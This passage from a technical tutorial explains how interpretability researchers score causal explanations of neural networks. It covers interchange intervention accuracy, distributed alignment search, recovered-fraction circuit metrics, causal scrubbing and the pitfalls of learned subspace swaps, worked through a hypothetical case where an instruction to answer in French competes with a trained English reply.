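For the tiny network, this gives (81.25 − 75) / 25, or 25%. In the $D$ and $I$ example, the merged-decision, irrelevant-site and always-instructed rivals each match the two-process model on 12 of the 16 pairs, so the floor is 75%. A raw IIA of 90% is 60% of the way from that floor to a perfect score.

Adding easy swaps does not improve the corrected score. If the network passes the eight swaps that all the models agree on, leaving them out lowers the raw score from 90% to 80% and the floor from 75% to 50%, but the corrected score stays at 60%.

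The corrected score still doesn't show which swaps failed. The top-row pair from the earlier table, with a $(2, 3)$ source and a $(0, 1)$ base, makes up one sixteenth of the swaps. A network could fail it every time, pass everything else, and score 93.75% raw and 75% corrected. The rivals all score zero on this pair, so the analyst should report the result for that pair separately.

### Learning which part to swap

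These examples take the alignment as given, but in a trained network the analyst has to find it, and a variable may not have its own group of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with another network for the same True-and-True task. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. Their values are −0.34 and 0.94 for (False, True), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (True, True), and the network outputs True if their sum is greater than 1.8. Copying the first unit from (True, True) into (False, True) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False, but the high-level model predicts True.

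If we turn the axes back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is the first input. Copying that coordinate instead and then returning to the original axes gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88. The output is True, as predicted. IIA is 100% with these axes, so the earlier failure came from the choice of axes.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from examples. For the $D$ variable it would go as follows:

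1. The analyst picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$ for the site. The network and the high-level model stay fixed throughout.
2. The search starts from a random rotation of the vector at that position.
3. For each training pair, the network processes the source and the base, and the rotation converts both vectors to the new coordinates.
4. The first $k$ coordinates of the source replace those of the base. The reverse rotation converts the result back, and the later layers run as usual.
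5. The analyst compares the network's output distribution with the high-level model's answer for the same swap, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference.
6. After many pairs, the analyst freezes the rotation and measures IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R_k^\top R_k\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

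Here $R_k$ consists of the first $k$ rows of the rotation matrix. The swap replaces the base vector's components in the chosen $k$ dimensions with those of the other vector and leaves the rest unchanged.

The authors trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, the same task as the hand-built network for shapes, and looked for a variable for each pair. The search found an alignment with 100% IIA on its training data. The best groups of whole neurons, found by exhaustive search, reached 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

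Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what a site represents. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a site with 100% IIA for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "vehicle". Within that site, they found a part that carried the identity of a single word, with 97–98% IIA. The site apparently held the two words separately, for later layers to compare. Similarly, a site that seems to hold the merged decision could hold separate inputs that later layers combine.

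Scores from such a search also need a baseline. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured one for several *MIB* tasks by swapping the same number of random directions as the search had used. For the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, random directions scored 33%, presumably because about a third of the swaps leave that position unchanged. Distributed alignment search averaged 77% across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, or 66% after correcting for this baseline. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, the search averaged 31% against 26% for random directions, a corrected score of 7%. This baseline doesn't show how much of the fit the search itself created, and that problem grows when the analyst allows more flexible maps than rotations.

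### Scoring the whole distribution

Distributed alignment search trains on the network's output distribution, but IIA scores only the top answer, so an English token with 51% of the probability counts as much as one with 99%.

Muratore and Mathis show that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, combines two separate measurements. Suppose the analyst lists the answers of interest, here an English and a French first token. Let $Z$ be the total probability that the network gives to the listed answers, and let $q$ be the way that probability is split between them. If $t$ is the target split and $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, then

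$$-\sum_i t_i \log p_i = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, q) - \log Z$$

The entropy $H(t)$ depends only on the target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, is 0 when $q$ matches the target and grows as they differ more. The last term grows as more probability goes to answers outside the list. Suppose after a swap the English token has a probability of 3%, the French one 1%, and unrelated tokens the other 96%. The English–French split is 75% to 25%, close to the 73% to 27% expected on a $(2, 1)$ prompt, but $Z$ is only 0.04, so the swap has probably damaged the network. It is best to report both numbers.

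The choice of target can change which site looks best. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces of Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice science questions, then checked whether a swap carried over the network's own answer to the source question. The mean divergence was 0.020 when they trained on the network's full distribution, 0.117 when they trained on its top answer alone, and 0.090 when they trained on the correct answer. Accuracy differed most on source questions the network had answered wrongly, where the swap carried over the wrong answer 85.9% of the time after training on the full distribution and 72.1% after training on correct answers. On the benchmark's own score, which rewards correct answers, the subspace trained on correct answers did slightly better, 71.45% to 70.03%. An override is a "wrong" answer of this kind, so studies of overrides should use the network's own answers as targets.

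Full distributions also make more swaps informative. When $D$ comes from a $(2, 3)$ prompt and the base is a $(0, 1)$ prompt, the two-process model predicts that the network will behave as it does on an ordinary $(2, 1)$ prompt. The analyst can measure that distribution directly, without assigning numbers to the pulls. With a $(2, 3)$ source and a $(0, 3)$ base, all the models predict French, but the two-process model predicts the distribution of a $(2, 3)$ prompt, while the irrelevant-site model predicts that of a $(0, 3)$ prompt. With the invented numbers, English would have a probability of 27% under the two-process model and 5% under the irrelevant-site model. Scoring by margin increases the number of pairs on which the two-process model differs from both the merged-decision and the irrelevant-site model from one to four.

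### Choosing and weighting the swaps

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats every such score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. Changing the distribution changes the claim. For example, a compressed model might match the original when each internal coordinate has a 10% chance of being swapped, but not when the chance is 50%. The analyst should therefore describe the distribution before giving the score.

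Pairs drawn at random are often uninformative, and *MIB* warns that they can miss crucial settings. Its multiple-choice task shows how to choose better pairs. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, with the second correct, and the source question labels them K, B, Q and D, with the fourth correct. If the site holds the correct option's position, a swap should produce A, the fourth label in the base. If it holds the correct option's letter, the swap should produce D. If both questions used the same labels, the two hypotheses would predict the same letter.

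For a task about the attributes of cities, *MIB* also balances the swaps that should change the output against those that shouldn't. In the $D$ and $I$ example, only 4 of the 16 pairs should change the answer, which is why an irrelevant site gets 75% for doing nothing. Balancing them lowers the floor for that rival but doesn't help with the merged decision:

| Weighting of the swaps | Merged decision | Irrelevant site | Always instructed |
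|---|---|---|---|
| all 16 pairs equally | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| only the eight pairs on which the models disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| half the weight on swaps that should change the answer | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| half the weight on the $(2, 3)$ to $(0, 1)$ swap | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| only the $(2, 3)$ to $(0, 1)$ swap | 0% | 0% | 0% |

It is therefore safer to list the rivals first and give extra weight to swaps on which they predict different outputs. The other swaps still serve as controls for damage caused by the swapping itself.

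A score weighted this way no longer estimates how often the two-process model is right about typical prompts. An analyst who also wants that figure can recover it by reweighting, as Asiaee does when sampling extra swaps of a kind that has been failing. Suppose conflict swaps make up 10% of the swaps the claim covers but half of the analyst's sample. Each conflict swap gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each other swap gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A model that fails on every conflict swap but no others scores 50% in the raw sample and 90% after weighting. The analyst can report both scores, along with the model's score of zero on the conflict swaps.

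Extra sampling matters most when failures are rare. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation grows in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which it fails. If an explanation fails on one input in a hundred, a random sample of 100 swaps would contain no failures about 37% of the time.

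## Scoring a model by how much performance it recovers

During a swap, any part of the network that the explanation has missed keeps working, so a high IIA doesn't show that the named sites are enough to produce the reply. Another kind of score tests this directly. The analyst names a set of parts, which researchers call a circuit, and corrupts everything else by overwriting it with activations that lack the relevant information. The recovered fraction is the share of the network's performance that remains:

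$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with only the circuit intact, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything corrupted. If the logit difference in favour of English is 2 for the full network, 1.7 for the circuit and 0.5 for the corrupted network, the recovered fraction is 1.2/1.5, or 80%.

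*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses this formula to study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. Here $M$ is the steered model and $\emptyset$ is the unsteered one, so the fraction measures how much of the steering effect passes through the circuit.

A simpler version, logit difference recovered, comes from work on indirect objects in GPT-2. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". The score divides the circuit's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by the full network's. Leaving out $m(\emptyset)$ assumes that this difference is zero in the corrupted network. That is reasonable here, because the corrupted activations come from sentences about three other people. It would be wrong in the French case if the corruption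 removed only the instruction, since the network would then favour English more than it did with the instruction.

For overrides, as for swaps, the target should be the network's own answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits this way by checking, for each prompt, whether the circuit and the full model choose the same answer from a list of candidates.

### Averaging over prompts

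Suppose the full network has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, the circuit has margins of 3.6 and 0.2, and the corrupted margin is 0 on both. Averaging the margins before dividing gives 1.9/2.5, or 76%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 90% and 20%, which average to 55%. The ratio of means is higher because it gives four times as much weight to the prompt with the larger margin.

The mean of ratios has a worse problem when a full margin is close to zero. If a third prompt has a full margin of 0.01 and a circuit margin of 0.5, its score is 5,000%. The mean of ratios rises to about 1,700%, while the ratio of means rises only to 86%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours the ratio of means, partly because the usual methods for finding circuits also add up effects over all prompts. It treats the extreme scores on prompts with small full-network scores as an artefact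 of the metric rather than a sign of major defects in the circuit.

That is less reassuring for a theory of conflict, because the margin is small when two pulls nearly balance, so the ratio of means gives the least weight to the most closely balanced prompts. The ratio can also be undefined. In the earlier $D$ and $I$ example, the margin is 1 on $(2, 1)$ prompts and −1 on $(2, 3)$ prompts, so with equal numbers of each, the mean margin is zero. Computing the score separately for each prompt type avoids this problem.

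### Causal scrubbing

A circuit is only a list of parts, whereas a two-process model also makes claims about what the parts represent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety research group, turns such claims into a test. It makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then measures how much performance remains. For the two-process model, it would work like this:

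1. Draw a reference prompt at random. Suppose it is a $(2, 1)$ prompt, which gets an English reply.
2. Draw another prompt with $D = 2$, perhaps a $(2, 3)$ prompt, and take the activations at the $D$ site from it.
3. Draw a prompt with $I = 1$, perhaps a $(0, 1)$ prompt, and take the activations at the $I$ site from it.
4. Take the activations that the explanation calls unimportant from one more random prompt, of any type.
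5. If the explanation also describes how earlier parts compute $D$ and $I$, build the activations in steps 2 and 3 by the same procedure, working back to the input.
6. Let the later layers run on this mixture, and record the loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the reference prompt's answer.
7. Repeat this many times and average the losses.

The subject of the request is among the things that step 4 randomises, so the loss here should concern only the language of the reply. The final score is

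$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the right answers among the inputs. This is the recovered fraction again, with lower loss counting as better performance.

This example's mixture combines the same two pulls as the earlier top-row swap, so if a $D$ site held the merged decision, the model would produce French and the loss would rise.

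Unlike IIA, scrubbing keeps the value of every high-level variable fixed and tests whether anything else matters. This makes it better at exposing omissions, but the only part of the high-level model it uses is which prompts share a value of each variable. A model with the same groups of prompts but the opposite rule, giving English whenever $D$ is smaller than $I$, would get the same score, although IIA would reject it. A trivial model that gives every prompt its own value at every site allows no replacements, so it scores 100%.

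Redwood Research first applied scrubbing to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They tested three claims about it: which attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) matter for the output, how two of those heads get their information, and how a third does. The first and second claims together recovered 88% of performance, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. Testing all three allows more replacements, mixing activations from as many as 51 inputs in one run, so the score is lower partly because more is being claimed.

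The other test concerned induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer language model, the simplest account of induction recovered only 35% of the model's performance. After several revisions, the account recovered 86%. Most of the revisions allowed information to travel along additional paths, so some of the improvement may have come from the revised account ruling out less.

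### How the choice of corruption changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices that define an ablation, which means deleting information from a network by overwriting activations. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
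| Size of the units | layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features |
| What to overwrite | a unit's output (a node), one connection between units (an edge), or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | zero, random noise, the mean over many prompts, or the value from another prompt (resampling) |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those the explanation specifies |
| Direction | corrupt a normal run, or restore normal activations in a corrupted run |
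| Which parts | the circuit itself, or everything outside it |

They then varied three of these choices for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference when they overwrote nodes with mean values and distinguished between token positions. Overwriting edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Using resampled values instead of means lowered the scores, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. The version that best matches the discoverers' hypothesis, which specifies both edges and positions, had a median score well above 100%.

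A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole network does, so the parts outside it must, on balance, work against that answer. Those parts are the most important ones to include in a theory of opposing pulls. Redwood Research gives a similar warning about causal scrubbing. Networks sometimes contain parts that restrain a rule of thumb in case it doesn't apply, as some heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit do. On prompts where the rule does apply, these parts only reduce performance, so an explanation that ignores them may seem complete when it isn't.

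The 87% was also a ratio of means. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures from the mean of ratios, the reverse of the two-prompt example above, so neither method always gives the higher score. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduced the network's behaviour on average but failed to do so on many individual prompts.

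They argue that the choice of corruption partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Replacing activations with resampled or mean values removes only the information that varies between prompts, so a circuit that picks the right name doesn't need to include whatever makes the network predict a name in the first place. The circuit does need to include it under zero ablation, which also removes the information the prompts have in common.

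This matters a lot for overrides. Suppose that on one prompt the trained response contributes 5 logits towards English and the instruction contributes 3 towards French, leaving English ahead by 2. The analyst's circuit contains every part that carries the instruction and none that carries the trained response. The table shows the circuit's score under three corruptions, assuming that the contributions add up and that zeroing the activations removes both contributions.

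| Corruption | Full network | Circuit intact | Everything corrupted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same request without the instruction | 2 | 2 | 5 | 100% |
| the request translated into French | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| all activations set to zero | 2 | −3 | 0 | −150% |

With the first corruption, the circuit scores 100% even though it leaves out the trained response. The corrupted prompt is still in English, so the overwritten parts keep contributing 5 logits. Scrubbing also fails to detect the omission if every prompt in its dataset is in English.

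### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still haven't settled on one procedure. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe incompatible metrics, missing baselines and results on hand-picked examples. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They recommend corrupting everything outside the circuit to test whether it is sufficient, corrupting the circuit itself to test whether it is necessary, and comparing it with same-sized random sets of parts.

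Some recent work does much of this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports how far the circuit's output distribution diverges from the full model's, the circuit's accuracy when everything outside it is replaced by resampling, the network's accuracy without the circuit, and the circuit's size. It also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the recovered fraction from the whole output distribution instead of one margin, and accepts a circuit when that fraction reaches 0.8.

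*Query Circuits* (2025) deals with scores above 100% by penalising overshoot and undershoot equally:

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

A circuit that recovers 130% of the model's performance scores 70% on this measure, the same as one that recovers 70%. This keeps extreme values from dominating an average, but it hides whether the parts left out of the circuit support the answer or oppose it. A study of conflict should therefore report the unbounded fraction too.

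The circuits found also depend on the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the resampling, averaging, intervention and pruning used to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and got many different circuits. It calls for researchers to routinely report how stable their results are.

Causal scrubbing remains more a standard to aim for than a commonly used test. One of its authors later wrote that it is moderately annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. He also thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model.

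In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make networks easier to explain faithfully by training small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at a target level with every other node fixed at its mean activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit, which closes a string with the matching quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

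Even these circuits are, in the paper's words, "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Scrubbing requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, which held for some tasks but not others. It also requires that a circuit still work when supposedly irrelevant parts take any of their normal values. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that using the mean does little harm, because pushing irrelevant parts to unusual values should usually hurt a circuit's score. They also found that performance collapsed when they removed each circuit from the network.

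They also explain why they did not use resampling from matched pairs of prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the part of the circuit that copies the name has the same activations in both. Overwriting those activations changes nothing, and the method would miss that part of the circuit. For the same reason, resampling between prompts that differ only in the instruction would miss the trained response.

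*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeats the method on English sentences, setting the pruned parts to zero. In a circuit that matches pronouns to names, an attention head that focused on the name before pruning attends equally to every token afterward. The circuit still works because the remaining parts respond strongly only to names. Pruning also changes what some nodes in other circuits respond to. Corrupting the rest of a network can therefore change what the surviving parts do, in which case a low loss is evidence more about the pruned network than about the original.

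### Two pulls that cancel

In the earlier prompt, the trained response contributes 5 to the margin and the instruction contributes −3, for a total of 2. An explanation that keeps only 3 of the 5 and −1 of the −3 also has a margin of 2. If the corruption removes both contributions, so that the corrupted margin is 0, the explanation scores 100% because the missing contributions, 2 and −2, cancel. It scores this even though it has lost 40% of the trained response's contribution and two thirds of the instruction's.

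The recovered fraction can't even tell whether the instruction is in the explanation at all:

| Trained response kept | Instruction kept | Margin | Recovered | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | 150% | 50% |

The third explanation has no opposing pulls, yet it scores as well as the complete one. The last explanation keeps more of both pulls than the second or third but scores worse on the bounded measure. This is the same problem as the arbitrary split of a margin described earlier.

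A search for small circuits could exploit this. A researcher commenting on the weight-sparse post reports similar problems when pruning other networks. He says that with enough parts to choose from, one can get almost any desired result from very few nodes by removing important parts whose effects cancel. He suggests corrupting random subsets of the excluded parts instead of always corrupting all of them. In the example, removing the excluded 2 but not the excluded −2 would lower the margin from 2 to 0 and expose the omission.

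For a claim about two processes, the analyst therefore needs a recovered fraction for each. The analyst can change one factor at a time and compare how far the margin moves in the full network and in the explanation. Translating the request into French removes the 5 logits of the trained response, so the full network's margin falls from 2 to −3. In the explanation that keeps 3 logits of the trained response and −1 of the instruction, the margin falls from 2 to −1. The explanation recovers 3/5, or 60%, of the trained response's effect. Removing the instruction raises the full network's margin by 3 and the explanation's by 1, so the explanation recovers 33% of the instruction's effect. The corrupted parts must have the same values before and after each change, or they will contribute to the difference.

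A single component that responds to both factors could also produce two high fractions. To rule this out, the analyst can leave only the parts assigned to the trained response intact, then only those assigned to the instruction, and measure both effects each time. If the two-process model is right and complete, the parts for the trained response should recover all of the first effect and none of the second, and the parts for the instruction should do the reverse. A site that holds the merged decision would recover both effects. If the two pulls don't combine additively, the size of each effect will depend on the strength of the other pull, so the analyst should repeat the measurement with a weak and a strong instruction.

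These fractions mean little unless the analyst also reports the replacement values, the prompts they came from, and whether nodes or edges were overwritten at all positions or only some. Saying that values were "resampled from other prompts" is not enough, since the instruction-only circuit scored 100% when the other prompt lacked the instruction and 0% when it had a French request.

The analyst should also report the raw margins and the results for each prompt, or at least the spread of results within each of the four prompt types. Suppose all the full margins are equal, and an explanation recovers 150% of the full margin on half of the $(2, 1)$ prompts and 50% on the other half. Both ways of averaging give 100%, even though the explanation is off by half the full margin on every prompt.

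## Checking that the search did not create the fit

A search such as distributed alignment search trains an alignment to make swaps come out as the high-level model predicts. With enough freedom, the search can find an alignment with high IIA even in a network without the high-level model's structure.

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that preserved the steps between them. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers proposed a stricter one, that the system's parts must have the same causal relations as the computation's parts. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's condition precise, but the condition is still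 too easy to satisfy if the mapping can take any form.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for neural networks. Their alignment maps rewrite a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length, in a way that can be undone. The analyst swaps some of the new numbers and then converts the list back into activations. A rotation is one such map. If every reversible map is allowed, then some map matches any algorithm perfectly to any network, on all swaps that use values from real inputs, provided that five conditions hold:

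1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of finite strings of tokens.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
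5. The network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds a map that works something like a lookup table. There are countably many prompts but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can put a code for the entire prompt into each of its new numbers. The analyst labels one of these numbers $D$. After a swap copies $D$ from a $(2, 3)$ prompt into a $(0, 1)$ prompt, that number holds the source prompt's code and all the others hold the base prompt's code. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can convert it into any activations that make the network reply in English. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. A small enough change to them leaves the reply the same,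 so there are enough for every mixture to have its own.

The two-process model predicts English for this pair. But another map could convert the same kind of mixture into activations that produce French, as the merged-decision model predicts. With a suitable map, each of these models would score 100% on all 16 pairs, including the discriminating swaps. The always-instructed model would still fail, because swapping a prompt with itself creates no mixture and leaves the network's answer unchanged.

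### What trained maps can do

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that anyone could learn one from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: identity maps, which only choose groups of whole units; linear maps, which are essentially rotations; and non-linear maps, which are small reversible neural networks.

The first experiment used a network of three 16-unit layers that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, with over 99% accuracy. Under linear maps, the IIA of the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons separately there. Under non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even when the network had random weights.

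The non-linear maps, however, reached an IIA of only about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object itself. Even on its own training data, the map reached no more than 55% with 1.28 million examples, but it exceeded 99% with only 1,000. How much of a fit the search can create therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the kind of map.

The next test used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved versions from throughout training. The prompts were indirect-object sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. At the middle layer, non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. After full training, the models with 31 and 70 million parameters still could not do the task, yet the maps also matched the algorithm to them,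 though less accurately than before training.

The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA before and after that point. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached perfect only once the model was fully trained.

The most useful experiment for judging a two-process model used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues had the networks compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", which is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". Each formula gives an algorithm with two intermediate variables. The researchers trained the networks to store one algorithm's variables in the second layer, then tested both algorithms there.

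| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| B and (A or C) | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | about 65% | about 100% |

Half of the swaps were meant to change the answer, so an irrelevant site would score 50%. The wrong algorithm scored up to 75% with linear maps. It would have failed a 90% cutoff with linear maps but passed with non-linear ones. A cutoff is therefore meaningful only if the analyst specifies which maps are allowed.

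### Restricting or testing the maps

The usual answer is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store information in linear subspaces. The results above give this some support, since the linear scores rose with the model's ability and distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one. But Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers arranged in a helix, and recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. A linear map can select the whole plane that contains the circle, so that case is not a serious problem. However, if a network stored $D$ in a form that no rotation could isolate, a correct two-process model would get a low score.

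A method that assumes linear storage also can't provide independent evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the inclination.

Another answer is to test the map on inputs it has not seen. The Pythia experiment already used new test sentences, and the random networks still passed, but the names in those sentences also appeared in the training sentences. When the test names were entirely different, the fit to the random network disappeared, while the fully trained network still had perfect IIA with a non-linear map and a reasonably high score with a linear one. The map for the random network had apparently memorised something about the names. However, the wrong algorithm in the table also passed on new inputs with non-linear maps, so this test doesn't expose every false fit.

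One could also penalize a map for its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations, because a complex probe can learn to compute the variable on its own. They tried subtracting the probe's score on arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors, but never settled on one method. Any such penalty requires a rule for trading accuracy against complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled one.

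### How a linear swap can create two pulls

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that even a one-dimensional linear swap can mislead, because it can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Suppose a site has two coordinates. The first is 1 for English requests and 0 for French ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but the network would favour English if it rose. Copying the whole site from an English request into a French one changes $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which has no effect on the reply. Copying only the part that lies along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ gives

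$$(0, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second coordinate is now ½, so the network moves towards English. A search that rewards English replies would select a diagonal like this one, and the analyst might mistake it for $D$.

The other diagonal, $(1, -1)$, gives $(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ and, if the network's response is proportional, moves it equally far towards French. An analyst could therefore find two opposing pulls of equal strength at a site that has no effect on the reply. This again splits a margin arbitrarily, but now swaps seem to confirm the split.

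Makelov and colleagues recognise that one could describe such a site as two real subspaces that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely as a general account, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in every MLP (a component that does much of the computation in each transformer layer) between two communicating parts of the network.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points to a real example in Makelov and colleagues' results on indirect objects. Swapping an MLP's activation along one direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the entire activation increased it by 8%.

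Wu, Geiger and colleagues responded in 2024 that, in Sutter and colleagues' summary, the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causation. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about control, since the diagonal can steer the model's reply. It is a weaker defence of a two-process claim, which requires both pulls to be active already on ordinary prompts.

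Makelov and colleagues accept some subspace swaps. They found another direction for the same task in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds, and supported it with further experiments on how the model uses it. They argue that swaps there are less prone to the illusion. An MLP has many directions that affect nothing downstream, so a search there has more ways to construct a false diagonal.

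### Comparing a learned swap with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose copying the entire state at the same site as a reference, since this involves no training. They prove that if you split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as the two diagonals do.

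Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Swapping the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt. The single directions found by distributed alignment search had typical effects 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. The excess came mostly from the usual training objective, which rewards ever higher probability for the desired answer. When they instead trained the search to match the effect of changing the prompt, the result was typically within 3% of that effect.

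Inside six small models, learned directions had significantly larger effects than whole-state swaps at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, learned directions changed the output but whole-state swaps had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small. Much of the excess disappeared when the researchers held attention fixed, so many of the learned directions had worked by changing how much later tokens attended to the site.

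Testing on new pairs did not reliably remove the excess. On one benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, it remained in 223 of the 224 cases where an excess was possible. But it often disappeared when the new pairs followed a different template or construction from the training pairs. Testing on new pairs of the same kind reveals what a search has memorised about particular examples, but it would not expose the false diagonal in the French example, which would work on all such pairs.

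For a two-process model, the analyst should compare the whole-state swap with the learned-direction swap on pairs that share an instruction, such as a $(2, 1)$ source and a $(0, 1)$ base. If a site holds both pulls, copying all of it from a $(2, 3)$ prompt into a $(0, 1)$ prompt leaves the reply in French, even though a correct swap of $D$ alone would change it. With the invented numbers and a site that carries all of $D$, both swaps on a same-instruction pair should raise the margin from −1 to 1. If the learned direction raises it to 3, half of its effect is excess. If the whole-state swap leaves the margin at −1, there is no evidence that the network uses $D$ at that site.

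### Swaps outside the normal range

The diagonal swap worked by giving the second coordinate a value it never has on an ordinary prompt. Grant and colleagues (2026), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, divide such departures from ordinary states into harmless ones, which lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Whole-state swaps can also cause departures when they replace the state at only some token positions. In one Pythia model, copying the states at two words of a film review changed the output about 20% more than changing the whole review did.

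A two-process model makes it fairly easy to check whether a swap produces abnormal activations. After the swap from a $(2, 3)$ prompt into a $(0, 1)$ prompt, the activations at the site and in later layers should fall within the range found on real $(2, 1)$ prompts, and the output should match the output on those prompts. Checking each unit separately can miss abnormal combinations of normal values.

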